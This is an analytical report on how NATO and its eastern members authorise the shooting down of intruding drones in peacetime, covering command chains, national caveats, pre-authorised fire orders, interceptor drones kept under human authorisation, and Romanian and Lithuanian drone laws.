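# Human authorisation of autonomous counter-drone weapons in NATO airspace

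## How NATO defends its airspace in peacetime and what interceptor drones add

Drones from Russia's war against Ukraine now enter NATO airspace often enough that members of the 32-country military alliance have begun to shoot them down over their own territory in peacetime. Fighter aircraft have done almost all of the shooting. Several countries on the alliance's eastern border are also buying interceptor drones, small uncrewed aircraft that destroy other drones by hitting them or setting off a small warhead next to them. Some of these find and hit their targets largely by themselves, which raises the question of what a person still decides, and when.

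If a propeller drone flying at 185 km/h crossed a border 20 km from a town, it would reach the town in about six and a half minutes on a straight course. In that time, someone would have to notice it, judge what it is, find a weapon within reach and decide whether to use it. NATO's rules of engagement (the orders that set out when, where and against what a force may use weapons) are classified. Outsiders therefore rely on published doctrine and law, officials' statements, and inferences about particular incidents, which are the weakest of these sources but often the only one available.

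### From a radar contact to a fighter

The Supreme Allied Commander Europe (SACEUR), who heads the alliance's military operations, is responsible for NATO's air defence. Allied Air Command, at Ramstein in Germany, runs the daily work through Combined Air Operations Centres (CAOCs), each of which directs air defence over a region. NATO (2026) lists three: Torrejón in Spain for airspace south of the Alps, Uedem in Germany for airspace north of the Alps, and Bodø in Norway for the Nordic region and the Arctic. Their areas overlap, so one centre can stand in for another, and together they monitor up to 30,000 air movements a day.

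A NATO video describes the standard response to an aircraft that transmits no identification code (the 106th Rescue Wing of the US Air National Guard hosts the transcript). A civilian or military radar detects the aircraft, and the CAOC receives an alert. Air traffic controllers try to make contact. If they fail, commanders may decide to send someone to look, and the CAOC chooses an air base based on the aircraft's position. Fighters stand ready there on Quick Reaction Alert, a round-the-clock duty on which pilots have 15 minutes to get going. Meanwhile, sensors keep following the aircraft, which air defenders now call a track.

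Much of this suits a lost airliner better than a drone, which has no pilot to answer the radio. Fifteen minutes is also more than twice as long as the invented drone needs to reach the town, so fighters have to be in the air before it crosses the border. On 17 October 2026, Romanian radar found a group of targets about 120 km east of Snake Island, in the Black Sea, and a pair of F-16s was on patrol before the first drone crossed the border, according to Defence24's *Romania battles drones. Is it doing better than Poland?* (2026). One drone entered Romanian airspace at 17:59 and an F-16 shot it down at 18:01. Another entered at 18:01 and lasted until 18:05, according to defence ministry times that Calea Europeană published in *MApN* (2026). Open water and a long radar view made this possible, and defenders have neither when a drone comes in low over farmland.

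The full sequence can also end without a shot. On 20 November 2026, during a Russian attack on western Ukraine, two Polish F-16s and two Swedish Gripens flew over south-eastern Poland under the orders of the CAOC at Uedem. The centre gave permission to fire if the target met the identification requirements, as Proto Thema reported in *Επικίνδυνη κλιμάκωση*, citing the Polish newspaper *Rzeczpospolita*. A Gripen pilot closed on what was probably a Kh-101 cruise missile but held fire because, in very bad weather, he could not confirm the target by eye or with the aircraft's electronic sights.

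### Air policing and air defence

For six decades NATO called its peacetime work in the air "air policing". NATO (2021) described fighters ready to scramble for "suspicious or unannounced flights" near allied airspace. Their task was to identify the aircraft and, where necessary, escort it. *NATO Turns Baltic Air Policing Into an Air-Defence Mission* (Defence Matters) explains that air defence instead assumes the object may be hostile and that commanders need the authority, sensors and weapons to defeat it before it reaches a target.

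NATO moved from air policing to air defence during 2026, and in July it gave pilots over the Baltic states broader authority to destroy threats. The interim step was Eastern Sentry, which NATO launched in September 2025 after some 20 drones had entered Poland. It sent extra fighters, surveillance and refuelling aircraft, and ground-based air defences to the eastern flank, and NATO has since made these part of its regular air defence. A NATO official told *Business Insider* that the new arrangement includes mobile fire teams and helicopters, as well as counter-drone equipment and new sensors under NATO command, as Adevărul relayed in *NATO trece de la poliție aeriană la un nou sistem de apărare*.

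Under air policing, the CAOC mainly had to choose which base to scramble from. In air defence, commanders also have to choose among quite different weapons, a growing number of which are on the ground near the border, a few minutes or less from the target.

### What crosses the border

Many of the intruders are Russian attack drones. The most common is the Geran-2, the Russian-built version of Iran's Shahed, a one-way propeller drone that carries a warhead. A faster jet-powered model, the Geran-4, first appeared over Romania on 8 September 2026. Some of these drones probably stray into NATO airspace because they get lost or Ukrainian defences damage them, but Western officials suspect that Russia sends others on purpose, according to the Kyiv Independent's *As Russian drone incursions escalate, NATO weighs costs of shooting back* (2026).

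Russia also flies decoys, above all the Gerbera, a cheap drone meant to draw defenders' attention and fire. Drones that came down in Romania on 3 May and 24 August 2026 had no warhead. Unarmed drones can still be disruptive. Defence24 reports that Romania closed three airports and sent up two F-16s and a helicopter when two Gerberas crossed from Moldova on 31 October. One turned back and the other vanished.

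Further north, the drones that enter NATO airspace are often Ukrainian. Ukraine sends long-range drones against Russian ports and refineries on the Baltic, and some end up in Finland, Estonia, Latvia or Lithuania. Estonia's defence minister, Martin Herem, counted 39 in his country's airspace in 2026, on 12 separate days (ERR News, *Over 30 Ukrainian drones breached Estonia's airspace in 2026*, 2026). Kyiv blames Russian jamming, while *Latvia says NATO jets activated after brief airspace threat* (Hindustan Times) reports that Moscow accuses Ukraine of using NATO airspace as cover. Herem agrees with Kyiv that the incursions are unintentional. He reasons, sensibly, that thousands of drones have attacked Russian targets near Estonia and only 39 crossed over, most of them for minutes. But he does not blame jamming alone, and lists human or technical error as possible causes alongside Russian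 electronic and physical defences. These are strike drones, so it is prudent to assume they are armed. One hit the chimney of the Auvere power plant on 25 March.

A crew watching a small, slow, low track on a radar screen will often be unable to tell which of these it is. After Italian jets destroyed a drone over Lithuania in September, the air force commander said only that it "likely" carried explosives, and the authorities did not comment on its origin, even though they had the wreckage by then, according to ABC News' *NATO jets down drone in Lithuanian airspace* (2026).

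### Incidents since September 2025

Reports of these incidents agree more closely on shoot-downs than on incursions. Romania's defence ministry counted six drones shot down by 18 October 2026, and Defence24 gives dates for six separate shoot-downs. The ministry counted 35 incursions over the same period, while the Kyiv Independent reports more than 40 in the first half of the year alone. The ministry separately lists 44 drones or fragments that it recovered or neutralised, and it warns that one incident may appear in several categories, so the Kyiv Independent's higher figure may combine categories. Estonia's six "crashed" drones include the one that a Romanian jet shot down. The Kyiv Independent's opening says civilians were killed in Romania, but its own account of the strike on Galați, like Defence24's, reports two people injured and no deaths.

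Accounts of what fell on Poland on 20 November also conflict. Early reports collected in The Vanguard USA's *NATO Council Meets on Russian Missiles That Hit Poland* (2026) listed one confirmed Kh-101, a probable missile and a jet-powered drone. Antena 3's *Finlanda și Islanda susțin propunerea Poloniei ca NATO să doboare rachetele rusești* reports two missiles and a drone. By 2 December, the Associated Press's *Poland urges NATO to consider destroying Russian missiles and drones* (2026) was reporting three missiles.

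Fakti.bg's *Over 12 days* (2026) identifies the jets that fired over Latvia in June as French. Euronews' *NATO jets twice tried and failed to shoot down a drone* (2026) describes the failed attempts, which took place over Lithuania one night in November. UA.News' *Latvia sent drones into the sky due to an unidentified drone* reports the latest incursion, on 27 November.

| Date | Place | Weapon | Outcome | Source |
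|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sept 2025 | Poland | Allied fighters | Fighters downed four of about 20 drones | Kyiv Independent |
| Dec 2025 | Black Sea, near Turkey | Not reported | Turkey downed one drone | Kyiv Independent |
| 19 May 2026 | Põltsamaa, Estonia | Romanian fighter | Fighter destroyed one drone | ERR News |
| 29 May 2026 | Galați, Romania | None fired | Drone hit a block of flats, injuring two | Defence24 |
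| 8 June 2026 | Latvia | French fighters | Fighters downed one drone | Kyiv Independent, Fakti.bg |
| 24 July 2026 | Padina, Romania | Eurofighter, then F-16 with a Sidewinder missile | Eurofighter missed; F-16 destroyed one drone | Defence24 |
| 26 July 2026 | Waters off Romania | F-16 in one case; other not reported | Two drones destroyed | Defence24 |
| 14 Aug 2026 | Latvia | NATO fighter | Fighter downed one drone | Kyiv Independent |
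| 16 Aug 2026 | Romania, 24 km inside the border | Spanish F-18s | F-18s downed one drone | Defence24 |
| 15 Sept 2026 | Pratkūnai, Lithuania | Italian fighters | Fighters downed one drone | ABC News |
| 17 Oct 2026 | Waters off Romania | Romanian F-16s | F-16s downed two jet-powered drones | Calea Europeană |
| 11 Nov 2026 (reported) | Lithuania | NATO fighters | Two attempts failed | Euronews |
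| 20 Nov 2026 | South-eastern Poland | None fired | Three missiles or drones fell; no injuries | Associated Press, The Vanguard USA |
| 24 Nov 2026 | Poland | None reported | Drone entered Polish airspace | Antena 3 |
| 27 Nov 2026 | Eastern Latvia | Fighters and an interceptor drone sent up | Brief incursion; no shoot-down reported | UA.News |

In total, 14 drones were shot down in NATO airspace, plus the one that Turkey stopped on its way in. None of these reports attributes a kill to an interceptor drone.

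### Why fighters fit the job badly

The usual objection to using fighters against drones is the price, but it is weaker for a single drone than it sounds. Shooting down a Shahed with a Sidewinder fired from an F-16 costs about $400,000, not counting the cost of flying the aircraft, while the drone is worth $35,000, according to the Kyiv Independent. Federico Borsari of the Center for European Policy Analysis, a think tank, points out that the missile is cheap compared with the damage a drone can do to people or critical infrastructure. Lieutenant General Guillaume Thomas, deputy commander of Allied Air Command, told *Newsweek* that NATO does not hesitate to use fighters and missiles when people or infrastructure are in real danger, as Vesti.bg relayed in *„Няма безопасно убежище“* (2026).

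The main problem is having to intercept drones repeatedly. Arun Dawson, an air power researcher at King's College London, told *Newsweek* that each interception draws on flying hours, maintenance capacity, crew readiness and scarce missile stocks, all of which NATO may need against far more sophisticated threats. NATO could sustain this for two drones a week, but not for two hundred in a night.

A propeller drone flying at 185 km/h is too slow for a jet fighter to follow comfortably, so the pilot keeps overtaking it and has to circle back, getting only a short look on each pass. The drone also flies low, and Herem said Estonia's radars detect objects below 100 metres only intermittently. At Galați, Romania had two F-16s and a helicopter in the air when contact with the drone was lost, and the explosion came a few minutes later.

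Ground-based missiles cannot easily fill the gap. Keeping Estonia's existing systems deployed day and night would take more than 1,000 people all year round, which in peacetime means constantly calling up reservists. Near the Russian border, crews also cannot fire in every direction, because munitions that miss their target fall to the ground. Justin Bronk of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, argues that even with cheap weapons, it is simpler to send a fighter after a single drone than to recruit, supply and house crews for thousands of short-range systems along a whole border. He would rather give the fighters cheaper munitions, such as laser-guided rockets. His argument holds as long as drones arrive one at a time and are detected in advance.

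### What an interceptor drone changes

NATO countries' best-known interceptor drone is the Surveyor, part of the American Merops system. It costs around $15,000, so about 26 Surveyors cost as much as one Sidewinder missile. Poland announced its first Merops in November 2025, Romania tested the system in April 2026, and Lithuania has been rushing to buy 48 Surveyors. Curtis King, a US Army general, credited Merops with about 40 per cent of Shahed interceptions in Ukraine. His figure is an official's claim about a country at war, where a miss over a field matters less than it would in Poland.

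An interceptor drone is cheaper than a missile and more mobile, since a small crew can launch it from a truck parked near whatever needs protecting. It relies on its own sensors for the final approach, much as a Sidewinder missile homes on its target without help once the pilot has fired. But a Sidewinder arrives within seconds, while an interceptor drone is much slower and may fly for minutes. Depending on the design, a person may be able to steer it or call it off for part of that time. The decision to attack, which a fighter pilot makes with one press of a trigger, can therefore be spread over the flight.

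People can control such a weapon in two ways. In human-authorised mode, it attacks only a target that a person has approved. An operator studies the track of the hypothetical drone, approves an attack on that particular drone, and launches the interceptor, which may then fly and home in on the target by itself. In human-supervised mode, the weapon selects and attacks targets within set limits, such as an area, a period and a type of target, while a person watches and can stop it. If the person does nothing because she is busy or unsure, the human-authorised weapon does not attack, but the human-supervised weapon goes ahead. An interceptor that guides itself can work in either mode, so nobody can tell from the word "autonomous" in a brochure whether a person or the weapon picks the target.

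### Force without a war

Because Ukraine is in an armed conflict with Russia, the law of armed conflict lets its forces attack a Russian military drone without having to show that it was about to hurt anybody. A NATO member at peace has no such general right. Its forces need a basis in national law or in self-defence against a particular threat, and some members lacked clear national rules for a long time. Romania and Lithuania both had to pass laws before their militaries could shoot down intruding drones in peacetime.

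A dispute in late 2026 showed how much the distinction matters. Poland's foreign minister, Radosław Sikorski, argued that shooting down Russian missiles over Ukraine, at Kyiv's request, could count as self-defence. Romania's president, Nicușor Dan, replied in effect that it would mean a state of war with Russia, and NATO's secretary-general, Mark Rutte, said that the allies had "no consensus" on it. The legal case is stronger over a member's own territory, but the hypothetical drone must still be something that the country's law allows its forces to shoot down. It may be Russian and armed, but it may also be an empty decoy or belong to a friendly government.

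## Who holds the authority to fire, and how it is passed down

Engagement authority is the power to order or permit fire at a particular air target. In NATO airspace it begins with governments, since each member remains responsible for defending its own territory. Governments can keep this power or delegate it to military commanders, who can pass it further down. Admiral Giuseppe Cavo Dragone, chair of NATO's military committee, said in September 2025 that, depending on the threat, the decision may rest with the pilot or go up to SACEUR (Defense One, *NATO members say they're confident, mostly coordinated*, 2025).

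### The NATO chain

The North Atlantic Council, where all 32 governments sit, makes the alliance's political decisions. It deals with policy rather than individual aircraft, and a committee on air and missile defence reports to it, according to NATO (2025). Below the Council, SACEUR has authority over the network of radars, command posts and weapons that defends allied airspace. *Joint ISR and Air C2*, an older article from JAPCC, a NATO-affiliated centre for air power, explains that SACEUR has delegated the peacetime task of guarding that airspace to the head of Allied Air Command, and that the CAOCs carry it out for that commander. The chain ends with a pilot or, on the ground, a weapon crew.

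That chain runs the mission, but it doesn't settle who may order a shot. NATO's public account of its air defence doesn't specify this either. The rules of engagement that cover it are classified, but two incidents offer some evidence.

Latvia's defence minister said that NATO command made the decision in the 8 June 2026 shoot-down over Latvia, according to *NATO Converts Baltic Air Policing Into an Air Defence Mission*, from the defence newsletter Großwald, which relays his remark second-hand. On 20 November, a Swedish Gripen pilot over Poland held fire. NATO's air operations centre at Uedem had permitted a shot but not ordered one, so the final decision was the pilot's. A pilot can decline to use such permission but cannot fire without it, however sure he is, unless a separate rule, such as self-defence, allows it.

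### National forces outside NATO command

SACEUR directs the aircraft and ground weapons that members provide for NATO's air defence. Everything else stays under national command, and the country that owns the weapon decides whether to fire it. The Associated Press (2025) describes defence as a national prerogative even inside the alliance, so Poland or Finland might use force to defend its territory and would then be responsible for doing so. NATO would probably be more cautious in a joint operation using equipment from several members. In September 2025, after that month's drone incursion, Polish officials said they would shoot down drones with or without NATO's permission.

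In Poland's national chain of command, the Operational Commander of the Armed Forces, General Ireneusz Nowak, is responsible for protecting the country's airspace and works through an Air Operations Centre. He can decide to shoot down an object that has entered Poland or authorise fighter pilots to decide themselves, according to UNN's *Russian drones over Ukraine have prompted Poland to update its rules*. No minister has to approve the individual shot.

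Polish pilots can evidently work in either chain. In September 2026, Nowak issued the order for Polish airspace himself, while the two Polish F-16s in the air on 20 November took orders from Uedem. A pilot needs to know before take-off whose permission counts, and this has not always been clear on the eastern flank. Jaak Tarien, a former head of the Estonian Air Force, recalled that there was once talk of nearly a dozen separate NATO missions there, with different contributors and command structures. In ERR News' *Going from air policing to defense yields clearer chain of command*, he argued for one permanent activity under one chain, so that nobody had to work out which mission an aircraft was flying when a drone appeared.

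### National caveats

A country that puts a jet under NATO command keeps a say over how NATO uses it. It can set national caveats, which are limits on what its own forces may do under that command. Some caveats restrict where forces can go, and others when they may shoot. During the war in Afghanistan, dozens of caveats governed which allied troops could fight and where, and defence officials complained that they made command "unnecessarily complicated" (DroneXL, 2026).

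Suppose Uedem has two pairs of fighters within reach of the invented propeller drone, and the government that owns the nearer pair has imposed a caveat that it must approve every shot. Uedem can send the nearer pair and wait for that government's answer, or send the other pair, which would take longer to arrive. A duty officer who knows about the caveat in advance can plan the night's patrols around it, but one who learns of it when the drone crosses the border has six and a half minutes to find a solution. In RUSI's *NATO agonizes over leaky air defenses while Russian threat grows* (2025), former NATO spokesperson Oana Lungescu similarly says that SACEUR needs "greater clarity" about the limits when he deploys forces.

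A senior military official told Defense One in September 2025 that some countries' caveats are legal limits, while others are administrative and require political approval. Administrative caveats can be lifted more quickly, because a government can drop the need for a minister's approval by changing its instructions, whereas parliament has to act if a statute forbids the shot. An analyst told Euronews (2025) that NATO was more willing than in the past to tackle caveats on the eastern flank, but called the idea that they might soon disappear altogether "far-fetched".

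### What the allies agreed at Ankara

NATO's leaders agreed at their Ankara summit on 7 and 8 July 2026 to turn the Baltic air policing mission into an air defence mission. Estonia had pressed for this since September 2025, when three Russian MiG-31 fighters spent about 12 minutes in its airspace. Lithuania's president, Gitanas Nausėda, said that allied forces could now take on wider responsibilities, according to European Pravda's *NATO to expand Baltic air policing mission* (2026).

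In ERR's *Liitlaste piloodid saavad suurema otsustusõiguse Eestis õhuohtudele reageerimisel*, Hanno Pevkur, then Estonia's defence minister, said that politicians would no longer need to be involved in shooting down a stray drone, unless a country had set its own restrictions. The Combined Air Operations Centre (CAOC) at Uedem would decide, because the Supreme Allied Commander Europe (SACEUR) had delegated nearly all of his powers in this area to it. Pevkur said the allies had also given what he called certain pre-authorisations.

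He then said that the control centre first identifies the object, for example by radar, and the pilot then identifies it by eye. Once it is confirmed that the shot can avoid or minimise damage on the ground, the pilot can fire and no longer needs a link to the capital. Politicians are no longer part of this sequence, but the control centre still is, and either of two checks can still prevent a shot.

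Some reports left out Pevkur's condition. European Pravda wrote that political consultation would no longer be needed before shooting down a drone in NATO airspace, without mentioning national restrictions. Großwald wrote in its headline that engagement authority was moving "from capitals to SACEUR", but added in the text that countries may still attach caveats to their own jets. If NATO command did take the decision over Latvia in June, the military chain of command could already decide at least some cases a month before the summit. The Ankara summit therefore probably made standard a practice that NATO had already begun.

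The details remain secret. ERR News' *NATO's Baltic Air Policing mission upgrades to air defense mission* (2026) quotes Pevkur as saying that the main difference lay in the powers of SACEUR and the pilots, and that "we cannot go into those details". Tarien said he could neither confirm nor refute that political approval had ended. He stressed that he was only assuming that a military officer on duty, with a screen and direct links to other observation posts, would make the decision, and he did not expect the chain of command to become public. There is also no public list of the caveats that remain. Pevkur said only that the restrictions had long been known and that rules on the use of force can differ between countries.

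The change took effect in August, at least for the fighters. When Italy took over the Baltic mission on 31 July, LRT's *Italian troops take over NATO Baltic air policing mission* (2026) still used the old name, and Lithuania's deputy defence minister spoke of what the transition would bring. Lithuania's defence ministry later confirmed that NATO had reclassified the jets as air defence fighters and integrated them into its wider air defence, according to Daily Baltic's *NATO shifted Baltic air policing to air defence mission in August* (2026). Italian jets made the first shoot-down over Lithuania in September. The ministry's statement concerned the status and flexible use of the forces, so it does not confirm that every power Pevkur described is in use. The shoot-down shows that fighters on the new mission can fire, but the mission's fighters had already fired twice under its old name.

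### Moving forces and permitting fire

Press reports often mistake new powers for SACEUR for a power to shoot, and the coverage before the Ankara summit was especially confusing. In June 2026, Politico reported a proposal to give General Alexus Grynkewich, the current SACEUR, more freedom to act against drones. NV's *NATO mulls elevating command authority to shoot down drones* relayed the proposal, but the article described only powers to move air defence equipment around the alliance and to set the alert readiness of military equipment, both without formal approval from governments.

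These two powers determine whether a weapon is in the right place and how soon it can act. Engagement authority determines who may use it on a particular target. SACEUR might move a missile battery from Latvia to Estonia overnight and order its crew to be ready within minutes, but the crew would still have to wait for approval from its own capital before each launch if the country that owns the battery required it. Conversely, a pilot may have full permission to shoot but be sitting on a runway 15 minutes from take-off.

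The distinction also helps to interpret older statements. In 2025, a senior NATO official explained the significance of air defence to Defense One by saying that SACEUR could quickly move a battlegroup from Latvia into Estonia and back again, which is about massing forces. Grynkewich told a US Senate committee in March 2026 that NATO was rewriting its standing plan for air and missile defence for the first time in decades. *U.S. Air Force Officer In Europe Implementing New NATO Air Defense Plan* (Altman, 2026) reported in mid-September that work to implement a new plan was under way. A defence plan may well contain both kinds of power, but progress on one does not show progress on the other.

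A NATO official quoted by Politico said that countries look to NATO when a drone enters their airspace, but that NATO needs them to "do their part" by dropping their restrictions. SACEUR's freedom to move equipment is therefore most useful to allies that also relax their limits on firing it.

### Three ways to give permission

Whoever holds engagement authority can use it in three ways. With case-by-case permission, the pilot or crew reports a target and waits for someone senior to approve the shot. Delegation passes the authority to a lower commander, who decides without seeking further approval. Pre-authorisation gives permission in advance to fire if stated conditions are met.

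| Form of permission | Who decides once the drone appears | If the link to the level above fails |
|---|---|---|
| Case by case | The minister or senior commander whom the crew must ask | No shot |
| Delegated | A lower commander, such as the duty officer at a CAOC | The lower commander can still decide |
| Pre-authorised | The pilot or crew, who check whether the conditions hold | The crew can still fire, even if a superior has since withdrawn permission |

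The hypothetical drone covers about 3.1 km every minute. Suppose radar first picks it up as it crosses the border. If the crew's request has to go to a CAOC, on to a capital and back, and this takes four minutes, the drone will be less than 8 km from the town when the answer arrives. If a duty officer with delegated authority decides in one minute, the drone will still be about 17 km from the town. Under pre-authorisation, the crew spends no time asking for permission but still has to establish that the conditions are met.

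A minister who approves a single shot can learn what the drone is doing and what lies beneath it. A commander who authorises fire in advance has to anticipate which drones may appear and set conditions that will suit them. If the conditions are too loose, the crew may shoot at something nobody had in mind, and if they are too strict, the crew will have to radio for an exception.

In practice, forces combine the three. According to Pevkur, the Baltic arrangement delegates authority to Uedem and adds some pre-authorisation. Dragone's remark that a decision may go up to SACEUR suggests that commanders can also reserve decisions about certain targets, most obviously crewed aircraft. Grynkewich has said that shooting down an uncrewed drone is a much easier decision than shooting down a crewed aircraft, which carries a higher risk of escalation, although commanders must still consider where the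 drone is, what is underneath it and what it threatens. It would make sense to let a duty officer decide about drones and to refer decisions about crewed aircraft to a higher level. It is not publicly known whether the classified rules do this.

### Poland's order of 17 September 2026

Poland has given the clearest public example of pre-authorisation. Polish fighters took off on the morning of 17 September during a Russian attack on western Ukraine, and the authorities warned residents of several districts near the border of a possible air attack. Flights stopped for about an hour at the airports in Lublin and Rzeszów. A Russian jet-powered drone came down near the Ukrainian village of Yahodyn, about 4 km from Poland.

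Cezary Tomczyk, Poland's deputy defence minister, told reporters that the operational commander had ordered the drone shot down if it crossed the border. Portal Obronny's *Wiceszef MON ujawnia* reports that he described this as an order with pre-authorisation. The pilot did not have to confirm with the commander that the drone was in range or ask permission to fire. The military recorded no violation of Polish airspace, so nobody fired.

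The order also followed a regular practice. Three days earlier, Tomczyk had said that the commander issues such orders in advance "in such situations", so that pilots and missile crews, including Patriot crews, are ready to use their weapons. AzerNEWS's *Polish military authorized to shoot down objects violating airspace* calls them standing orders, but Tomczyk's words suggest that the commander gives a new one for each dangerous situation. Giving a new order each time is a useful safeguard, because the permission ends with the raid and does not stay in force if someone forgets to cancel it.

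Pre-authorisation is useful because a drone near the border leaves little time for a decision. At 185 km/h, a drone 4 km from the border would reach it in 78 seconds, and a jet drone would reach it sooner. Some of Poland's military commanders were in parliament when they got the news. Do Rzeczy's *Atak przy granicy z Polską. Kamery w Sejmie nagrały reakcję generałów* reports that a television camera filmed an officer entering the chamber to speak to Tomczyk, who went out and then came back for his phone. This doesn't show that anyone needed for a decision was out of reach, but a pilot who already has permission to fire does not need to contact the generals first.

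Tomczyk said the order let the pilot shoot "automatically" once he detected the object, but on the same occasion he called identification in peacetime absolutely necessary because of the huge risk of a mistake, such as shooting down a light civilian plane. These statements are consistent only if pre-authorisation removes the need to call the commander but not the need to identify the target. At the time, Polish pilots had to fly close enough to identify a target by eye. From 1 October, radar readings and other data could be enough, according to Kyiv Independent's *Poland to ease rules for shooting down drones, missiles entering from Russia*. A similar order issued today could therefore let a pilot fire without consulting anyone on the ground or seeing the target.

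The order also applied only up to the border. Tomczyk said that shooting down drones over Ukraine was on a completely different level and would need agreement across the whole alliance. Poland's commander could prepare his pilots to fire at a drone if it crossed into Poland, but the one that hit Yahodyn was outside his authority for its entire flight.

### Speed against political control

The main argument for passing authority down is time. The Geran-2 that hit the block of flats in Galați in May 2026 had been in Romanian airspace for only about four minutes. A cabinet cannot meet in that time, and a single phone call uses up a good part of it. Tarien adds that the officer on duty is better placed to decide, since he can watch the screen and talk to the observation posts, while a minister knows only what he is told over the phone. Tomczyk also argued for leaving these decisions to people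 in uniform, because they take the risk and the responsibility and know the most. The senior official who spoke to Defense One saw a danger in hesitation, and thought that Vladimir Putin might start to direct incursions himself if he saw weakness in NATO's response.

Defenders often fail to shoot because they cannot find or identify the drone, not because they lack permission. Over Galați, the Romanian forces lost contact with the drone, and a pilot who cannot find the target cannot use authority to fire. Over Poland on 20 November, the pilots had permission but could not identify what they were chasing. In both cases a better sensor would have helped more than a shorter chain of command. Faster permission matters when the defenders can see the drone, know what it is and have a weapon within reach. They should show that such cases occur before they give up a safeguard to save a minute.

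Political control has two separate justifications. One is the risk of error. On 30 July 2026, a Polish F-16 pilot following a Russian missile in Polish airspace came close to shooting down a Ukrainian MiG-29 near the border. Nobody had told him it was there. Rzeczpospolita's *Ireneusz Nowak nie wyklucza, że 30 lipca mogło dojść do bratobójczego ognia* (2026), published four days before the pre-authorised order of 17 September, reported that Nowak did not rule out that the incident could have ended in friendly fire.

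This is a weaker argument for making pilots ask first than it seems. Nowak's side had not seen the MiG either, so the pilot would have been asking an operational commander who did not know it was there, and a minister would have known no more. Asking a superior prevents a mistake only when the superior knows something the pilot does not. The remedy for this kind of error is to share information before anyone fires. Tomczyk said on 17 September that Poland had a "full exchange of information" with Ukraine and that its commander could also draw on Ukrainian, American and NATO radars. If so, the exchange had improved a good deal since July.

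The other justification is that some shots carry political consequences that no officer should take on alone. When Russian MiGs entered Estonian airspace in September 2025, some people on social media asked why nobody had shot them down. Tarien defended the decision to fly alongside them instead, and the incident ended peacefully. Governments should decide whether to risk a clash between NATO and Russian pilots, because a minister is responsible for the consequences in a way that the duty officer is not.

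It is usually argued that governments can exercise this control beforehand, by approving the conditions for firing instead of each shot. This works better for drones, which have nobody on board and present similar situations, than for crewed aircraft, where much depends on the pilot's apparent intent. On balance, the evidence favours letting military commanders decide about drones, using the time this saves to identify targets, and keeping politicians involved when there may be people on board.

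Großwald argues that, after Ankara, responsibility for a misidentification over Vilnius would lie with NATO's military command rather than with a national government. This may be right about who makes the decision, but its account of who would take the blame is doubtful. The missile would come from one country's aircraft and land in another's territory, and both governments would have to answer to their voters.

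### How far down authority can go with an interceptor drone

A crew with a Merops system could be under either the national or the NATO chain of command. If a country buys the system for its own army, the crews will normally start out under national command. In Poland, that should put them under the operational commander when they defend the country's airspace. The country can also provide them to NATO, which now counts counter-drone systems among its air defence forces and directs such contributions through SACEUR. These general arrangements don't establish which chain a particular crew is under on a given night.

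Under NATO command, the powers that allies were discussing in June 2026 would let SACEUR send interceptor drone crews to whichever stretch of border had seen the most incursions, and raise their readiness before a large Russian attack. These powers suit interceptor drones well because the crews' trucks are far easier to move than a missile battery. But a crew that moved to another country would still be bound by its own country's caveats and would also come under the host's law, so it might have to wait for permission to fire that it did not need at home.

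Suppose a crew of four has parked at the edge of the threatened town and must ask permission for each shot. Their interceptor flies at an assumed 250 km/h. If they launch it as the drone crosses the border, it meets the drone after about two and three-quarter minutes, 11.5 km from the town. If it misses, they have almost four minutes for another attempt. If the crew has to wait four minutes for permission, the interceptor meets the drone only 4.4 km out, and after a miss the drone reaches the town in less than a minute and a half. A delay in permission matters more when the weapon is slow, so the pressure to pass authority down to the crew will be greater than it was with fighters.

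Poland's orders cover Patriot units, which shows that pre-authorisation can extend to crews on the ground. But a Patriot unit has a powerful radar and a command post, while a four-person crew with a truck may depend on others for most of its information about the airspace. The crew also has to drive, set up, launch and guard the equipment, so the person watching the screen may have nobody free to check her judgement. Even a trained fighter pilot had a near miss with the Ukrainian MiG. A small crew that can see only one approaching dot would be less able to tell that a friendly aircraft was nearby.

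It would therefore be sensible to divide the decision. A CAOC or national operations centre, which can compare civilian flight data, allied radar data and Ukrainian warnings, would decide whether a particular track is a permitted target. The crew leader would then decide when to launch, and could refuse if something looked wrong. Nobody would have to phone the capital before a launch, and the four-person crew would not have to identify the incoming object alone.

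Because an interceptor drone, unlike a missile, takes minutes to arrive, the centre could also let the crew launch at once and keep checking while the interceptor is in the air, provided that someone can still call it off. In the example, this would give the duty officer up to two and three-quarter minutes, less the time the interceptor needs after its commit point, the last moment at which a person can stop it. The orders would have to state what happens if the officer has not decided by then, or if the link fails on the way. If the interceptor turns away unless someone confirms the attack, launching early saves time and still leaves the decision to a person. If it attacks unless someone stops it, permission to launch is permission to fire, and should be given to the crew leader as such.

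## What national laws allow forces to shoot down in peacetime

A commander can delegate engagement authority only if the law gives his forces the power to fire. Romania, Lithuania and Germany have all changed their laws since the start of 2025 to let their forces shoot down drones in peacetime, but under different conditions. Romanian law would allow forces to shoot down the hypothetical drone as soon as it crossed the border. In Lithuania, the drone might have to enter a closed zone first, and in Germany, the power to fire would depend on who had sent it.

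### What makes a drone a lawful target

Romania has the simplest rule. Its forces may destroy, disable or take control of a drone that crosses the border illegally and flies without authorisation, under Article 21 of *Lege privind controlul utilizării spațiului aerian național* (Camera Deputaților, 2025). The lower house adopted the law on 19 February 2025, and Romania enacted it that May. Previously, the military could act against an unauthorised drone in peacetime only if it threatened a military facility or was inside a designated training zone (Marica, 2025, *Romania enacts law allowing military to down unauthorized drones*). Three parties voted against the law and a companion law on peacetime military missions (Anghel, 2025, *Legea pentru doborârea dronelor, adoptată de Camera Deputaților*).

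Article 21 doesn't require proof that a drone is armed. It covers an empty Gerbera decoy, a Geran-2 and a stray Ukrainian drone alike. But it allows destruction only as a last resort. Whoever decides must consider the level of threat and all the circumstances, give priority to protecting life, and comply with international law. The payload therefore affects whether destruction is justified.

A separate chapter covers "air vehicles", meaning objects other than aircraft, such as missiles and guided munitions. The decision to shoot one down must take account of a real and serious threat to national security, life and property. A one-way attack drone could arguably come under either chapter, since it flies like a small aircraft and ends its flight like a missile. The classification determines who decides. Commanders designated by the heads of the defence and security institutions decide on drones,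 while people named by the Supreme Council of National Defence decide on missiles. The orders that implement the law should specify which chapter covers one-way attack drones such as the Geran, because a crew has no time to find out whom to ask for authorisation.

Lithuania's forces used to need evidence of danger before they could shoot down a drone, but reports differ on the exact test. Skėrytė (2025), in *Lithuania's MoD seeks more power to use military force against drones*, wrote that an aircraft had to pose a real threat to facilities of national importance. Sytas, reporting for Reuters, wrote that a drone had to be armed or an imminent danger to such facilities. On 23 September 2025, parliament added a power that depends on where the drone is. The chief of defence can close part of the airspace and set rules for it, and the defence minister can decide to use force against a drone that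 breaks them (LRT, *Lithuanian military gets legal powers to shoot down drones in peacetime*, 2025). Of parliament's 141 members, 117 supported the bill.

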